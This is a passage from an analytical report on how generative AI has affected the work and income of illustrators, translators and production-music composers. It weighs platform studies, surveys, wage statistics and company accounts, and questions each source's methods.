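On Pixiv, the most prolific 1 percent of artists, who had posted more than about 12 times a month, reduced their uploads by about 15 percent. The bottom half, who had posted once a month or less, increased theirs by 7 percent. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details.

But the number of uploads is a poor measure of an artist's tier. An illustrator who spends five weeks on each book cover and posts nothing else would be in the bottom half, while a student who posts a quick drawing every other day would be in the top 1 percent. Kim and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found falls of 21 to 38 percent among more selective groups: photographers whose work a site's editors had picked out and artists whom a site had featured. This suggests that recognized artists reacted more strongly,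 but some may have been protesting AI companies' use of their pictures as training data rather than responding to lost demand.

Kim and colleagues also report a larger effect on commercial illustrators, those who usually link to a site where they sell something, but this is weak evidence that AI did more harm to people who sell their art. Commercial illustrators' uploads fell by 14.3 percent relative to those of commercial comic artists, while other illustrators' uploads fell by 9.4 percent relative to those of other comic artists. These baselines diverged after the launch, when commercial comic artists' uploads rose by about 12 percent relative to those of other comic artists. Commercial illustrators' uploads actually rose by about 6 percent relative to those of other illustrators.

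Viewing pictures on Pixiv is free, so none of these figures measures income. An upload is partly an advertisement for paid subscriptions, books and private commissions. This helps reconcile the results from Pixiv and Mihuashi, since an artist with more paid orders has less time to post free pictures. The loss of bookmarks is more worrying for illustrators, because each picture reaches fewer potential customers. If this has already reduced illustrators' incomes, the drop might show up in earnings data.

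### Artists' pay in US statistics

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) finds little sign of a fall in pay. Makridis compared US artistic occupations with higher and lower AI exposure from 2017 to 2024, using employers' payroll records and a census survey that includes the self-employed. In the payroll data, the estimated effect on earnings was slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations in 2023, but only in some versions of the analysis.

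The census data are more useful for illustrators, many of whom are freelancers. Makridis reports in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* that artists in more exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, though some of that gain had faded by 2024. Their working hours rose more clearly and stayed higher. If hours rise while earnings hardly change, artists earn less per hour, so this reassuring result could hide a loss. AI may not be the cause, however, because hours began rising in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

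These figures are weak evidence about illustration, because the exposure scores measure what language models can do. Composers score about 0.70, animators and special-effects artists 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. The study therefore largely compares people who compose or plan with people who perform. Illustrators could lose half their commissions to image generators without any change in these scores. Performers are also an awkward comparison group, because the pandemic closed theatres in 2020 and their work was still recovering when ChatGPT was released.

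US occupational statistics also group illustrators with painters and sculptors, so a loss among illustrators might not show up in the average. Even an average for illustrators alone could mislead. Suppose five illustrators earn $60,000 a year and five earn $20,000, for an average of $40,000. If three of the lower earners give up and everyone else loses a tenth of their income, the average rises 9 percent, to about $43,700, even though every illustrator is worse off.

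In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis writes that AI's early effects may fall on hiring, contracts and bargaining before they reach pay. Surveys of illustrators cover some of these effects directly.

### What illustrators report

The Association of Illustrators (AOI), a British professional body, surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026. 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) reports that 46 percent had lost work because a client chose to use AI, up from 32 percent in the 2025 survey. Clients had pressed 31 percent to lower their fees and asked 27 percent to work faster. More than half said their income from illustration had fallen in the previous 12 months, but the AOI also blames a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets.

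Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate its value, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more in 12 months, and nearly a quarter put it at £10,000 or more. A £10,000 loss can't consist of menu pictures that clients would otherwise have done without. At least some of these clients had budgets for professional work. The Mihuashi study might have missed losses like these because its data end in February 2023.

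AI also changed the work that remained. Clients had included AI images in their briefs to about 62 percent of respondents, and had asked 36 percent to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, reports that comic artists had also lost jobs to AI and been hired to redraw or refine its output. These redrawing jobs could be new demand from clients who would never otherwise have hired an illustrator, or they could be replacing commissions for whole pictures.

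The 46 percent figure probably overstates how common these losses are. The Association of Illustrators (AOI) recruited respondents through an open link and asked them to share it. Its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, begins by listing reduced fees, shorter deadlines and other harms, and says the results will support campaigning and talks with the government. The AOI also asked illustrators unaffected by AI to respond, but people who have lost work have more reason to spend ten minutes on the form. If they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 30 percent, and if they were three times as likely, about 22 percent.

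Self-selection is less of a problem for the rise from 32 percent if it was equally strong in both years. But anger about AI could have drawn more of the affected illustrators into the second survey.

Other surveys give very different figures, partly because they ask different questions. In a survey of 689 British comics creators, 36 percent knew or believed they had lost work or income to AI, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *Cartooning International*. This is lower than the AOI's figure for illustrators, which fits the Pixiv results, although the question was broader. In Japan, only about 12 percent of the manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers in an online survey said AI had reduced their income over the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. An illustrator who lost one commission and found another would count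 in the AOI's 46 percent but not in Japan's 12 percent.

A third survey shows how much wording matters even within one group. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, questioned 378 visual artists, most of them in North America, between October 2025 and January 2026. Ninety percent said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, but only 54 percent said it had reduced their income. Nearly all respondents were probably professionals, because the researchers checked portfolios or recruited through a professional convention and artists they trusted. Their opinions weren't typical, though, since 99 percent disliked generative AI. The researchers acknowledge that a survey about AI's effects on work may attract people with strong complaints.

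### Fees and experience

These surveys provide only weak evidence about which tier lost the most. Some of Jiang and colleagues' respondents said that publishers strongly discouraged AI while advertisers increasingly used it, and one said that art directors would blacklist an illustrator caught using it. If these attitudes are common, editorial and book illustration may be better protected from AI than advertising work, even where the fees are similar. But an art director who forbids illustrators to use AI may still have a smaller budget for them.

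In the AOI's survey, 60 percent of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalized group had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the others. The gap could reflect the kinds of commissions each group relied on, discrimination by clients or a difference in who chose to respond. Neither 新京报 nor Corrêa de Brito breaks the figures down by fee or years of experience, which would be much more useful for assessing the high tier.

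Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* breaks down rates by experience, using a survey of 403 illustrators. The median day rate was £425 for those with two to five years' experience and £450 for those with 11 to 20 years', a difference of only 6 percent. Commoditization would produce such a small premium, but the premium may have been just as small before AI. Day rates are also a poor guide to income, since only 41 of the 342 illustrators who explained their pricing usually charged by the day. About half charged a fee for the whole project, so an experienced illustrator could earn far more than a newer one by winning larger projects, even if their day rates were similar.

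The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025), which summarizes another survey of the profession, provides the most direct evidence against hollowing out. Median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK and shrinking for part-timers. This would fit a market where established professionals keep their clients while people with a few small commissions lose theirs. But the survey also found more illustrators taking jobs outside the field to supplement their income. If struggling full-timers take such jobs and become part-timers, the median for the remaining full-timers rises even if none of them earns more. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by surveying the same illustrators from year to year.

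## Translation: jobs, pay and volume

Translators have competed with free software for almost thirty years, far longer than illustrators have, so translation is the longest available test of what happens to skilled workers when a passable substitute is free. Most of the figures below are job counts or per-word rates. Few measure clients' total spending, and much machine-translated text was produced free of charge.

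### One price cut and two jumps in quality

In *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, the Oxford economist Carl Frey traces machine translation back to a 1954 experiment on an IBM computer. The first widely used free service, Babel Fish, arrived in 1997, and Google Translate followed in 2006. Google Translate used statistics from huge numbers of texts that existed in two languages, and it became a phone app in 2010.

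Anyone who only needed the gist of a text could already get a free translation in 1997. Since then, free translation has mainly improved in quality. Under the quality model, translators should lose their least demanding clients first as it improves.

The first big improvement in machine translation came when Google switched to neural networks in 2016 and 2017, about six years before ChatGPT. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* uses the switch as a natural experiment on a large freelance platform. The switch reduced the number of translation jobs, both across the market and for individual translators. According to an earlier version, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, jobs on the platform fell considerably for the languages that the new system covered, and they fell more for standardized texts than for creative ones.

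Vacancies for staff translators held up better. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD paper, tracks online job advertisements in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, concluded in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translation apps had not reduced the number of advertisements. This doesn't contradict the platform studies, because a company can keep its in-house translator and stop sending small texts to freelancers. Even if the number of vacancies held steady, it might have grown without the software.

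The second improvement began in late 2022 with language models, which, unlike older systems, can follow instructions about tone and terminology. Demand for translation on freelance platforms fell again within a year, and Qiao, Rui and Xiong argue that translation had already passed its inflection point.

### Words translated and money paid

Google reported in 2016 that its service translated more than 100 billion words a day. Matching that would take 40 million professional translators working at 2,500 words a day each, several times as many as exist. Nearly all of this text must therefore be market expansion, made up of messages, reviews and web pages that nobody would have paid a person to translate. But if even 1 percent of it replaced paid work, that would be the output of 400,000 people, so the total is almost no help in estimating how much work translators lost.

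In ELIS (2025), a survey of the European language industry, companies and freelancers reported using machine translation in more than half of their work. The share seems to be higher in China. Fan (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports on a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing. Citing an industry report, Peng said that Chinese companies completed nearly 30 percent of translation tasks with technology alone, and about 40 percent by having a person correct a machine's draft.

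It is much less clear that this growth brought in more money. Frey puts the US translation industry's revenue at $33.5 billion in 2012 and $37 billion in 2021, a rise of 10 percent. US consumer prices rose by about 18 percent over the same period, so revenue fell in real terms unless the figures are already adjusted for inflation. The figures also look too high for the US alone, where roughly 74,000 interpreters and translators earn about $4.4 billion a year in total, so they may describe the world market.

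European language companies' revenue has been falling. In the ELIS survey, half of the companies reported lower revenue in 2024, by an average of 19 percent, while 18 percent reported an average increase of 16 percent. If revenue at the rest was flat, the average company's revenue fell by between 6 and 7 percent. Most of these companies are small, and ELIS cites an index in which larger ones had flat revenue. *Europe's Language Services in Decline* (Volkova, 2025) also finds falling revenue and employment in company data.

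In China, the industry's output fell in 2025 while the number of translators rose by 0.9 percent to about 6.9 million. More people sharing less money would fit commoditization, but Peng pointed out that the official figures leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. Clients may be spending at least as much as before but paying more of it to software companies, so the market could be growing without that growth reaching translators.

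### Local use of Google Translate

In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) tested the effect of machine translation on jobs by checking whether translators' employment grew more slowly in parts of the United States where use of Google Translate rose more. They measured use by local interest in Google Translate. The full study, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, covers 695 local labour markets from 2010, when the app came out.

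A simple comparison of this kind could understate any harm to translators if towns with many new immigrants had both more searches for Google Translate and more work for interpreters. It could also overstate the harm if people turned to the app because their town was short of translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an *instrumental variable*, something that changes how much people use the app and could affect translators' jobs only in that way. They added placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where the app should have no effect. Both methods supported the main result.

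Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) gives the estimate as a 0.71 percent drop in translators' job growth for a slight rise in use. Read as percentage points, this means that a city with 1,000 translators and 5 percent growth would have gained about 43 jobs instead of 50 if use had been one point higher, without anyone necessarily being dismissed.

Frey estimates that the occupation added about 28,000 fewer jobs nationwide between 2010 and 2023 than it would have without the software. Official statistics put the number of jobs in 2023 at 78,300. If the estimate is right, there would otherwise have been about 106,000, so the occupation grew but was still roughly a quarter smaller than it could have been.

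The national total is less certain than the local comparison. Clients can send written work anywhere, so when a company in Boston switches to Google Translate, the translator who loses the job may live in Ohio. A comparison of cities misses that loss, so the true effect could be larger. But estimating a national total from local differences requires an assumption about what would have happened if nobody had used the app, which can't be observed in any city in the data.

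Llanos-Paredes and Frey also found that machine translation reduced employers' demand for all five foreign languages they examined, including Spanish and Chinese. Some bilingual office workers presumably translated as a small part of their jobs, and a count of translators doesn't include them.

### From slower growth to fewer jobs

Official figures for 2025 suggest that slower growth has since become a decline. The table combines data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* with data from earlier editions reported by the trade news site Slator. The pay figures cover employees only.

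| Year | Jobs | Self-employed | Employees' median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | No figure | $46,120 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 32%, or about 25,100 | $57,090 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 28%, or about 20,700 | $60,170 |

The number of jobs grew by 15 percent in the seven years after neural translation arrived, then fell by 6 percent in the next two. Almost the whole fall was among the self-employed, while the number of employees was about 53,200 both before and after it. Freelancers do much of the written work that AI can draft, while many employees interpret in schools and hospitals, so one would expect this pattern if AI were the cause. But estimates of self-employment in such a small occupation are noisy, and counts also depend on how the occupation is defined. Data USA's *Interpreters and translators*, for example, counts 82,682 people for 2024.

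A fall of 6 percent is also small compared with the fall on freelance platforms, where del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that demand for skills such as writing and translation dropped by 20 to 50 percent. The national figures combine translators with interpreters, and a freelancer who loses half their work still counts as employed.

Forecasts have changed more than the job count. In 2017, the Bureau expected 80,300 jobs by 2026. It now expects 75,400 by 2035.

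Pay for employed interpreters and translators has risen more slowly than prices and than pay in the typical occupation. Wagedex, which compiles official wage data, calculates that their median pay rose by 16.1 percent between May 2019 and May 2025, compared with 24.5 percent for the median occupation. US prices rose by about a quarter, so their median pay buys less than it did in 2019. Their pay was 25 percent above the median for all workers in 2016 and 18 percent above it in 2025.

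The best-paid employees do not appear to have fared worse than the rest. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, the top tenth earned at least $46.68 an hour, or about $97,100 a year. By 2025 that threshold had reached $103,660, up 7 percent, against 5 percent for both the median and the bottom tenth. If the high end were being hollowed out, top pay would have grown more slowly than the rest, but this comparison leaves out most of the freelancers who lost work.

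### How post-editing changes a job

For many translators the main change has been in what they do for their money. A typical post-editing job goes like this:

1. The agency's software compares the client's text with a store of earlier translations and fills in sentences that match.
2. A machine translation system drafts everything else.
3. The translator reads each sentence beside its draft, and accepts, corrects or rewrites it.
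4. The agency pays for each word of the original text, at a lower rate than for translation and often with a further discount for the matches.

*Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) collected rates from freelancers in Belgium in the summer of 2024. For work from English into French, agencies paid a median of €0.09 a word for translation and €0.05 for post-editing, a discount of 44 percent. Only 12 people reported each rate, but the medians are good enough for an example. The example assumes that a translator produces 300 words an hour without a machine draft.

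| Task | Rate per word | Words per hour | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | €0.09 | 300 | €27.00 |
| Post-editing, one third faster | €0.05 | 400 | €20.00 |
| Post-editing, 45% faster | €0.05 | 435 | €21.75 |
| Post-editing, 80% faster | €0.05 | 540 | €27.00 |
| Post-editing, more than twice as fast | €0.05 | 700 | €35.00 |

Post-editing pays better per hour only if it makes the translator more than 80 percent faster. In Merali's experiment, translators with a language model took 31 percent less time, so they worked 45 percent faster. At these pay rates, a translator who sped up that much would earn about a fifth less per hour.

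Deductions for matches mean that translators must work faster to break even. Some of Girletti and Lefer's respondents said that agencies expected them to correct certain sentences for free. If those sentences made up 15 percent of a text, the average rate would drop to 4.25 cents a word and the translator would need to reach 635 words an hour.

Better drafts should help, and today's models are stronger than those in Merali's trial. A translator who can safely process 700 words an hour gains a lot, until the agency lowers its rate to 4 cents a word. A fee per word also leaves the translator with the risk that a bad draft will take longer to fix. This is probably why 59 of the 81 respondents who answered thought an hourly rate was the most suitable way to charge for post-editing. But respondents gave 63 examples of agencies paying by the source word for this work and only 9 of agencies paying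 by the hour.

More volume could in principle make up for the lower rate, but human translators can get more work from a growing market and still be worse off. If cheaper translation led clients to order 45 percent more words, the translator in the third row would work the same hours as before but earn 19 percent less. To keep the same income, that translator would need 80 percent more words and, at the same speed, would have to work 24 percent longer hours.

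Few translators work entirely this way. About half of the Belgian respondents offered post-editing, and those who gave a share said it made up 27 percent of their work on average. Only 21 percent of those who did it for agencies were satisfied with what they earned from it. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites a British survey in which the average share was 23.5 percent and translators who did more post-editing felt their pay was less fair.

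### Bulk text and direct clients

The cheapest written work seems to have lost the most value. Huxiu's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026) profiles four Chinese translators, one of whom runs a company that charged 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters for high-end written work in 2017. Rates of 150 to 200 yuan are now common, and quotes of 30 to 40 yuan are easy to find at the bottom of the market. The fall is probably smaller for any one kind of text, because only the 2017 rate is for high-end work. But the article reports that agencies have cut their rates repeatedly since 2024, by 5 to 15 yuan each time.

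Translators who deal directly with clients do better. In the Belgian survey, the median rate from English into French was 14 cents a word for direct clients and 9 cents through agencies. From Dutch into French, where the samples are larger, the medians were 10 and 9 cents. Two thirds of translators with direct clients were satisfied with their income from that work, compared with one third for agency work. The agency's share explains some of the difference, and a single survey can't show whether AI has widened it.

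One of the Chinese translators now takes only jobs that pay at least 250 yuan per thousand characters, finds clients through a personal following online and earns a steady 110,000 to 160,000 yuan a year from translation. This translator also relies on the salary from a main job in quality compliance at a drug company.

### Medical work, interpreting and books

Medical and legal work should be safer for translators, since errors there do more harm. The Chinese company owner moved into medical work and now charges direct clients 8,000 yuan (about $1,100) a day for top-level interpreting, compared with 3,500 yuan for a day's interpreting in 2017. Yet the company's yearly revenue is 600,000 to 700,000 yuan, still below the 700,000 to 800,000 it made before the pandemic. Higher rates combined with lower revenue suggest that less of this work is available, or that the rest of the business has suffered.

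Interpreting has held up better than written translation. ELIS cites outside research that found companies specializing in interpreting and audiovisual work were thriving. But the lower end of interpreting is also at risk from AI. According to Huxiu, organizers of small and medium-sized events in China now use AI subtitles, and interpreting orders have fallen by at least 20 percent. Confidential meetings and conferences with a lot of live discussion still need human interpreters.

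Working conditions can also get worse without any loss of jobs or pay, and official job and wage figures would not show it. For *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, Thompson (2026) spoke to employees of LanguageLine, a US company that provides interpreters by phone and video. They described heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

High-stakes interpreting doesn't guarantee high pay. Interpreters employed by US hospitals earn a median of $63,000, only 5 percent more than the median for the occupation as a whole. Lingua Media Connect's *What does Translation and Interpreting Studies know about the economic lived realities* (2026), by a doctoral researcher in Britain, describes low pay and insecurity among interpreters in outsourced public services. Outsourcing gives public bodies a reason to choose suppliers on price, even when a mistake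 could do serious harm.

Literary translation has a different kind of protection, because readers and critics notice style. In the study of Google's neural system, translation work fell less for texts with cultural and emotional elements than for analytical ones. Peng told his audience in June 2026 that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation. But publishers of popular fiction have started to try printing machine translations that a person has corrected.

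Two cases had different consequences for translators. In 2024, the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced a trial of AI-assisted translation into English for fewer than ten commercial novels. It chose books whose English rights it had not sold and did not expect to sell. Those books would probably have had no English edition without AI, so the trial expands the market and creates work for anyone who edits the drafts. In late 2025, French translators protested that Harlequin's French publisher was dropping the freelancers who translated its romances and turning to an agency that used AI drafts with human correction. Those books already had paid translators, so this is substitution. Neither publisher was replacing the translator of a prize-winning novel, and romances are nearer the middle of the market than the top.

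### Does responsibility protect translators?

A contract or a birth certificate often needs a translation signed by a qualified person. The signer takes responsibility for the translation but doesn't have to write the first draft. Suppose a certified translator charges €60 for a document: €40 for an hour of translating and €20 for checking it and taking responsibility. If AI cuts the translating to 15 minutes, the translator could charge €30 and still earn the same hourly rate for translating. Every document would still need a translator's signature, but far fewer translators could do all the work.

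Whether the price falls to €30 depends on competition. If few people hold the qualification, they can keep charging €60 and be better off. If thousands do, some will undercut the others. In this case, certification would protect the high tier's role, but its paid hours would still shrink.

Quebec offers a partial test, because "certified translator" is a reserved title there. Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of the province's professional association in late 2025, and 92 percent of those who gave their details were certified. Many reported losing work to AI, and more respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing. When asked whether AI had made them think of leaving the profession, 29.4 percent said yes and 17.8 percent were undecided. In the European survey, where far fewer respondents probably hold a reserved title, almost one in four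 freelancers was considering giving up freelancing.

These results count against the idea that certification protects translators, but they are weaker evidence about certified documents. The most common specialism in Quebec was general translation, for which many clients don't need a certified translator. The survey was also small, with 175 complete responses from about 2,750 members, and self-selection could bias it, as it could the surveys of illustrators. The Canadian government's Translation Bureau, a major employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030, which is a better sign of pressure on high-stakes work.

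Clients who want someone to hold responsible may not insist on a translator. An agency with insurance could promise to pay for errors in AI translations, as Adobe offers legal protection for generated images. This would suit a company translating a contract if the agency's errors were rare enough to insure cheaply. It seems less likely to work for a dosage label, where an error could do harm that money can't undo and a regulator may want a qualified person to have read the text.

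Court interpreting is better protected than signed documents because the qualified person has to do the whole job. Most US states require certification for court interpreters, and an interpreter has no time to correct a machine's draft while a witness is speaking. AI would have to replace the interpreter entirely, and a court would have to permit that. The protection could last a long time, but it depends on court rules, and a state that can't find or afford enough interpreters has a reason to change them.

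## Music libraries: uploads, listening and licences

Composers can earn from a library track for years, whereas translators are usually paid for a text once. Lost work may therefore take a long time to show up in composers' income. Most of the figures below count uploads, streams or companies' revenue, and very few measure what composers earn.

### How libraries and composers earn money

The customer's money reaches the composer by a different route at each level of the market.

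| Level | What the customer pays | What the composer usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription library | A monthly or yearly fee for any number of tracks | A fee from the library for each track, sometimes with a share of later income |
| Traditional library | A fee for one track in one production | A share of the fee, royalties when the production airs, or both |
| Commissioned score | A fee for music written for one film, game or advertisement | The fee, and often royalties too |

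Epidemic Sound's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the subscription level. The Swedish company owns all the rights to its catalogue of about 55,000 tracks. It pays composers upfront, splits royalties with them equally and adds a bonus.

Broadcast royalties pass through a *collecting society*, an organisation that charges broadcasters, shops and other users of music and divides the money among composers and publishers. These royalties matter a great deal to library composers. According to the Production Music Association's *ORFIUM Returns as Presenting Sponsor of the 2023 Production Music Conference* (2023), library tracks made up 57 percent of the music played in advertisements and promotional spots on US television. That figure does not measure how much the tracks earned.

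Subscriptions had cut prices well before AI could write a usable track. Suppose a traditional library charges $50 a track and a subscription costs $15 a month. A subscriber who uses five tracks a month pays $3 for each, so the library needs many more customers to earn the same money. MIDiA Research's *Music sync market forecast*, which looks ahead to 2030 from a 2021 baseline, describes this pattern, with lower prices offsetting growth in the number of licences sold. It also forecasts that libraries will grow faster than the rest of the market for music in films, advertisements and games. Meta, Facebook's owner, has given away library tracks for social-media posts since 2017.

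### Uploads and streams

AI has clearly increased the supply of music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. In November 2025, Deezer (2025) reported over 50,000 a day, or 34 percent of uploads. By mid-2026 the number was nearly 75,000, or 44 percent, according to Music Week's *Deezer launches online AI music detector covering 20 streaming platforms*.

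These figures imply that other uploads hardly changed, at about 97,000 a day in November and 95,000 in mid-2026. AI tracks seem to have added to other uploads rather than replaced them, whereas on the stock image platform the number of new human-made pictures fell. But musicians may upload to streaming services without expecting to earn much, so steady uploads don't show that they are earning as much as before.

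Few people listen to the AI tracks. They account for 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters typically upload tracks and have software play them to collect royalties, which Deezer withholds when it detects the scheme. If 85 percent of the streams in the latest figures were also fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would be about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

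This probably understates what listeners would accept, because Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57 percent of people have AI music in their playlists, although 74 percent of streaming users think they have none. One track among hundreds would count, so people may be listening to very little AI music. Still, the result suggests that people who prefer human-made music often don't notice when a track is AI-made.

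### What video-makers choose

Even a perfect count of genuine streams would be a poor measure of licensing. A music library's customer is a video editor, who chooses a track once, and a million viewers may then hear it without choosing it. An AI track used in a successful advertisement might have no streams.

The American music college Berklee (2026) asked more than 1,000 video-makers, musicians, marketers and music supervisors where they get music for videos. The three most common answers were sounds saved from TikTok and Instagram (45.5 percent), YouTube's Audio Library (41.4 percent) and the library inside their editing software (34.6 percent). Nineteen percent used generative AI to find or create music. According to Berklee's *BEATL x Adobe Present In Sync* (2026), which covers the same survey, 32.7 percent had at some point published something with an AI-generated track as its final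 music.

That is much better evidence of demand than Deezer's uploads, because these people used the music. It doesn't show how often they used it or what they would have used otherwise. Someone who switched from YouTube's free library to a generator, for example, took no money from a composer that month. The sample was also unusual, since 92 percent of respondents put their own original music in videos, which few wedding videographers or marketing departments could do.

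Video makers may soon choose some of their music inside YouTube. One More Shot AI's *The Great AI Music Sorting Has Begun in 2026* (2026), a blog post, describes a new YouTube tool for people whose videos contain someone else's music. The tool generates four free instrumental tracks, and swapping one in removes the music owner's claim on the video. If it works as described, it competes directly with cheap library subscriptions and could also reduce the advertising money that libraries collect when people use their tracks without a licence.

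### Library companies' results

Epidemic Sound's accounts are the most detailed evidence on subscriptions. The company says its revenue grew by 29 percent in 2024. Its net sales then fell by 6 percent in 2025. The table is in millions of Swedish kronor.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | 1,917 | 1,804 | −6% |
| Sales to the largest customer | 434 | 318 | −27% |
| Sales to everyone else | 1,483 | 1,486 | 0% |
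| Sales earned over time, probably mostly subscriptions | 1,049 | 1,049 | 0% |
| Advance payments from customers at year-end | 234 | 263 | +12% |
| Music bought for the catalogue | 115 | 111 | −3% |

The largest customer accounts for the entire fall. The company doesn't name this customer, but it is probably YouTube, which the company mentions in its report when it blames lower revenue on a change in how a large platform shares out royalties. Sales to all other customers were flat, but the company says a stronger krona reduced the value of its foreign sales, so sales to these customers grew somewhat in the currencies they paid in. The rise in advance payments also suggests growth, unless customers merely moved from monthly to yearly plans.

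So subscribers hadn't left in large numbers by the end of 2025. The slowdown is harder to dismiss, because some people who would have become customers may have started generating their music instead. The accounts can't show how many.

The last row is the closest measure of composers' income. Epidemic Sound spent 3 percent less on new music, while its personnel costs rose by 20 percent, partly because of a reorganisation. The row leaves out composers' share of royalties, and the drop could easily reverse the next year. But the row still shows that a library can keep its subscribers without paying composers more.

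Epidemic Sound's policy is to sell human-made music and offer AI tools alongside it. Its Adapt tool lets customers rework existing tracks, and the company set up a $1 million bonus pool for the artists whose music customers rework. The company argues that large customers need legal certainty that AI-only suppliers can't offer. Stock image companies made a similar argument until most AI image companies began to offer legal protection too.

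Artlist, an Israeli company that also began as a music library, went much further. CTech's *Artlist reaches $260 million in ARR as it repositions around AI* reports that Artlist's annual recurring revenue grew by 50 percent in 2025. This is weak evidence of demand for library music, because Artlist now sells AI-generated video, images, voices and music alongside its catalogue. Despite this growth, the company plans to lay off about 200 of its 500 employees, according to CTech's *Unicorn Artlist to cut 200 jobs, 40% of workforce* (2026).

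Among smaller libraries, Jamendo's licensing business grew in 2025, according to its owner, Winamp Group (2026), which gives no figure for the growth. The group's total revenue, on its preferred measure, fell from €2.30 million to €2.15 million. Jamendo plans to sue several technology companies in the United States over the alleged use of its catalogue to train AI.

### Surveys and royalties

Composers are worried, but the main surveys don't show how much income they have lost. The illustrators' surveys, though flawed, included questions about lost jobs. *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Moore, 2026) reports a survey of more than 2,630 members of the British collecting society PRS for Music. Seventy-nine percent were worried about competition from AI music, up from 74 percent in 2023. *Over 70 percent of musicians fear AI, says French-German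 study* (Trends MENA) describes an earlier French and German survey of over 15,000 people, in which 71 percent feared that AI would make it impossible to earn a living.

The German collecting society GEMA took in €1.34 billion in 2025, up from €1.33 billion in 2024, and had €1.15 billion to distribute, up from €1.13 billion. These totals also include concerts, radio hits and much else, so they offer only limited reassurance about library music.

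A collecting society's total can also stay the same while library composers lose income. Broadcasters often pay a society one overall fee for its whole repertoire, and the society divides the money according to what each broadcaster played. Suppose a broadcaster pays €1 million a year and plays 10,000 minutes of music, so each minute earns €100. It then fills 2,000 of those minutes with generated tracks that earn no royalties. If the fee stays the same, the other 8,000 minutes earn €125 each. The library composers who supplied the lost minutes are €200,000 worse off, and other composers are €200,000 better off. The total would fall only when the broadcaster negotiated a lower fee.

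Composers who use AI themselves also affect how the money is divided. In the podcast episode *The PROs Say Yes to AI Music. Should You?*, Kropf discusses a policy on partly AI-generated works by three North American performing rights organisations (PROs), ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN. If composers can use AI to write twice as many tracks and register them all, more tracks compete for the same airtime, and the average track earns less.

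### The CISAC forecast

The most widely quoted figure on AI and music is a forecast that composers could lose 24 percent of their income by 2028. It comes from CISAC's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024). CISAC is the international confederation of collecting societies, and it hired the consultancy PMP Strategy to do the work. For music, the method has three steps:

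1. Project collecting societies' income to 2028 from past trends, as if generative AI didn't exist.
2. Estimate what share of each kind of income AI music will replace. The study uses 30 percent for digital services and about 22 percent for television, radio and music in public places.
3. Multiply the two and add up the losses, which come to about €4 billion in 2028.

The result depends almost entirely on the percentages in the second step, which come from interviews and workshops with collecting societies and other industry experts. The societies have a strong interest in better legal protection, and predicting a large loss helps them argue for it. The forecast also assumes that current conditions won't change, counts only music made entirely by AI, and leaves out income that doesn't pass through a collecting society, such as upfront fees from subscription libraries.

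The study predicts that AI music will bring in about 60 percent of music libraries' revenue by 2028. Some of that revenue could come from new customers, so composers could lose less than 60 percent. The study doesn't separate new spending from lost sales of human-made music for libraries, but it does for streaming, where it predicts that AI music will take about €10 billion from human-made music and add only €1.4 billion in new spending. On that assumption, nearly nine tenths of AI's streaming revenue would come at the expense of human-made music.

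The study's streaming forecast looks much too high so far. It expected AI music to earn about 5 percent of streaming revenue in 2025. On Deezer, AI tracks still get only 1 to 3 percent of streams in 2026, and the company pays nothing for the streams it detects as fraudulent. Deezer is a single service with an unusually strict policy, but a more permissive service would need many times Deezer's share of genuine AI listening to reach 5 percent.

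The forecast for composers' income is harder to check. If a loss of €4 billion is 24 percent of their income, they would earn about €16 billion to €17 billion without AI and €12 billion to €13 billion with it, which is at least as much as in 2023. Royalties could therefore rise slightly every year, as GEMA's did, even if the forecast is right. The prediction about libraries can't be tested yet either, because no public figure covers the whole trade. Epidemic Sound's steady subscriptions show only that AI hadn't caused a rapid collapse at one large company.

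### Selling music to AI companies

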